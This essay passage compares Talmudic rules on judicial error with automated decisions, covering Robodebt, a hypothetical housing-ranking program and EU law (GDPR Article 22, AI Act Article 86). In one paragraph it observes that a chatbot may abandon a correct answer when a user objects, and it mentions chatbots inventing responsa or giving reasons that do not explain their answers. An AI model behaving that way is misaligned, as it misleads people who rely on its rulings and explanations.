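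The people concerned could give an AI system the authority it lacks by accepting it. An argument on 18Forty, a Jewish podcast and website, is that a rabbi's authority comes from the community he leads and not from a diploma. Abraham agrees that a town's rabbi gets formal authority from the community's consent, and adds that the community could also appoint a cattle herder. In Mishnah Sanhedrin 3:2, a litigant agrees to be judged by three cattle herders, and the Sages do not let him withdraw. Two litigants might similarly agree to accept a chatbot's decision, though a jurist could object that even an unqualified judge has to be a person.

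Miriam has not agreed to anything like that. The reasons for forbidding a second rabbi to permit what the first has forbidden hardly apply to her, because a chatbot has no dignity to protect and the prohibition that Rabad says attaches to the item requires a real ruling. If she relies on a chatbot's answer and eats a forbidden chicken, she is in the same position as someone who followed a passer-by's advice.

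If Rabbi Levi instead copies the chatbot's answer and gives it to her as his own, he has ruled, and the ordinary law of error applies to him. Nevins (2019) also considers human responsibility in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, which the Conservative movement's law committee approved by 18 votes to none. His first question is whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf, such as work on the Sabbath. Abraham's column is about whether the answer is correct, so it leaves open who is responsible when it is wrong. A person could accept AI as an expert and still hold the rabbi who passed on its answer responsible.

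### An analogy for automated decisions

Rav Sheshet was talking about human judges, so his distinction applies to software decisions outside Jewish law only by analogy. Roughly, if software broke an explicit rule, every decision that depended on the breach would be void. If the rules left a choice open and the software made a defensible but unusual one, the decision would stand, and the loser might receive compensation.

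The rule for errors in weighing opinions might suit a housing office whose software ranks families for a vacant flat. The law lets offices give more weight to either overcrowding or illness. Most put illness first, but this software puts overcrowding first. By the time the family that lost complains, the other family has moved in. Evicting them would correct one hardship by causing another, so the office might leave them there and compensate the family that lost.

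Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was automated but did not use AI, is an example of the first kind. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to look for overpaid welfare benefits. The software compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the annual income in their tax records. If someone did not provide other evidence, it divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in each fortnight.

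But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in six months of full-time work and receive benefits for the other six, while earning nothing. The software would average her income to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including those when she was on benefits, and calculate that she owed money.

In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that one such debt was invalid, because averaged income could not establish that the woman owed it. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money, drop the remaining claims and pay a further A$112 million. In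 September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

In the Talmud's terms this was an explicit-law error, because anyone could point to the statute. It also resembles the case of a judge who orders a payment on a question the Talmud left unresolved. Some people with steady earnings may have owed what the software calculated, but the government had to prove its claims, and an average did not prove them. Even the decisions that happened to be right would therefore be void, and the government would have to start again with evidence.

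The Royal Commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was not lawful. Ben Menahem holds that a judge who knowingly departs from the law has made no error. Applied to Robodebt, his view would protect the debts because lawyers had warned officials. Shapira's view, under which it matters only whether the ruling contradicts the law, gives a much better result.

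Repayment was comparatively simple because the government was both the judge and the winning litigant, and it still had the money. Under Karo's rules, each person would get back what he had paid, as Reuben gets back his 100 zuz from Simon. The rules provide no compensation for the distress of being pursued for a false debt.

### Where the analogy fails

A judge's mistake usually harms one litigant, who can come back and show it to him. Robodebt repeated one mistake hundreds of thousands of times. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, set aside several debts because averaging income did not prove that the money was owed. The government did not appeal, but continued to average other people's incomes for more than two years. Under Sanhedrin 33a, the court reverses the ruling in front of it, but the judge does not have to look for others he has misjudged.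 Horayot is closer to the Robodebt case because it concerns a court that misleads the whole public, but the remedy is a sacrifice.

Repetition also undermines the idea of a weighing error, because Rav Papa's judge errs by departing from what most judges do. If one program ranks every housing applicant in the country, its choice, however poor, is the general practice from the first day. The standard for judging that choice would have to come from elsewhere, such as the practice of the officials the program replaced.

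With an AI system, there is also no judge who can concede the mistake. The Rosh's test depends on whether the judge would have accepted the source he missed. This is easier to determine with ordinary software than with a proud or forgetful judge, because an engineer can add the missing rule and run the case again. A chatbot's concession is weaker evidence of a mistake, since it may apologise and change a correct answer merely because the user objects. HalachaBench's organisers asked every question three times to check whether the answers were consistent. Harel's remark that an AI apology is not real humility is therefore relevant to the apology's value as evidence as well as to character.

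When a system gives no reasons, errors in weighing are harder to prove than errors in explicit law. The student can prove her case with a payslip and the statute, even if nobody shows her the code, but the family that lost the flat has to know how the software weighed illness to prove theirs. Under Ovadiah Hedaya's rule about rulings without reasons, the least transparent systems would be the hardest to challenge. Nevins notes that neural networks can have up to 150 layers between input and output, which makes them inscrutable to people. A chatbot will supply reasons if asked, but someone who has seen it invent a responsum can't assume that those reasons explain its answer.

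A weighing error is tolerable partly because someone may have to compensate the loser. The usual reason for excusing human experts from paying is to encourage them to judge. That reason does not apply to a program, though the company that sells it might claim to need the same encouragement. Unless a law or a contract makes the office or the company liable, each may blame the other when the loser seeks payment.

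### What European law allows

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still state their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

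The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the article broadly. In 2023 it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In 2025 it held that the person must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed.

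Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including many used for credit, jobs and public benefits. The rules for these systems are taking effect in stages. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 covers decisions that a human made with the system's help. It gives a right to an explanation but not to a new decision, so it resembles a litigant's right to a written ruling.

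A scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside Article 86, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. Article 22 would cover it, since that article applies to any automated processing of personal data. Neither article distinguishes between decisions that break a rule and decisions that choose poorly. Neither makes a mistaken decision void, and the person who reviews it may reach the same result.

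The GDPR also provides for compensation, but only if someone has infringed it. Suppose a lender's software lawfully weighs an applicant's history in an unusual way and refuses her a loan. She can require a person at the lender to review the decision. Even if the reviewer decides in her favour, she has no claim under the GDPR for losses caused by the first refusal. Karo and the Rosh, by contrast, would both make an unlicensed expert pay Reuben for a weighing error that nobody could undo.
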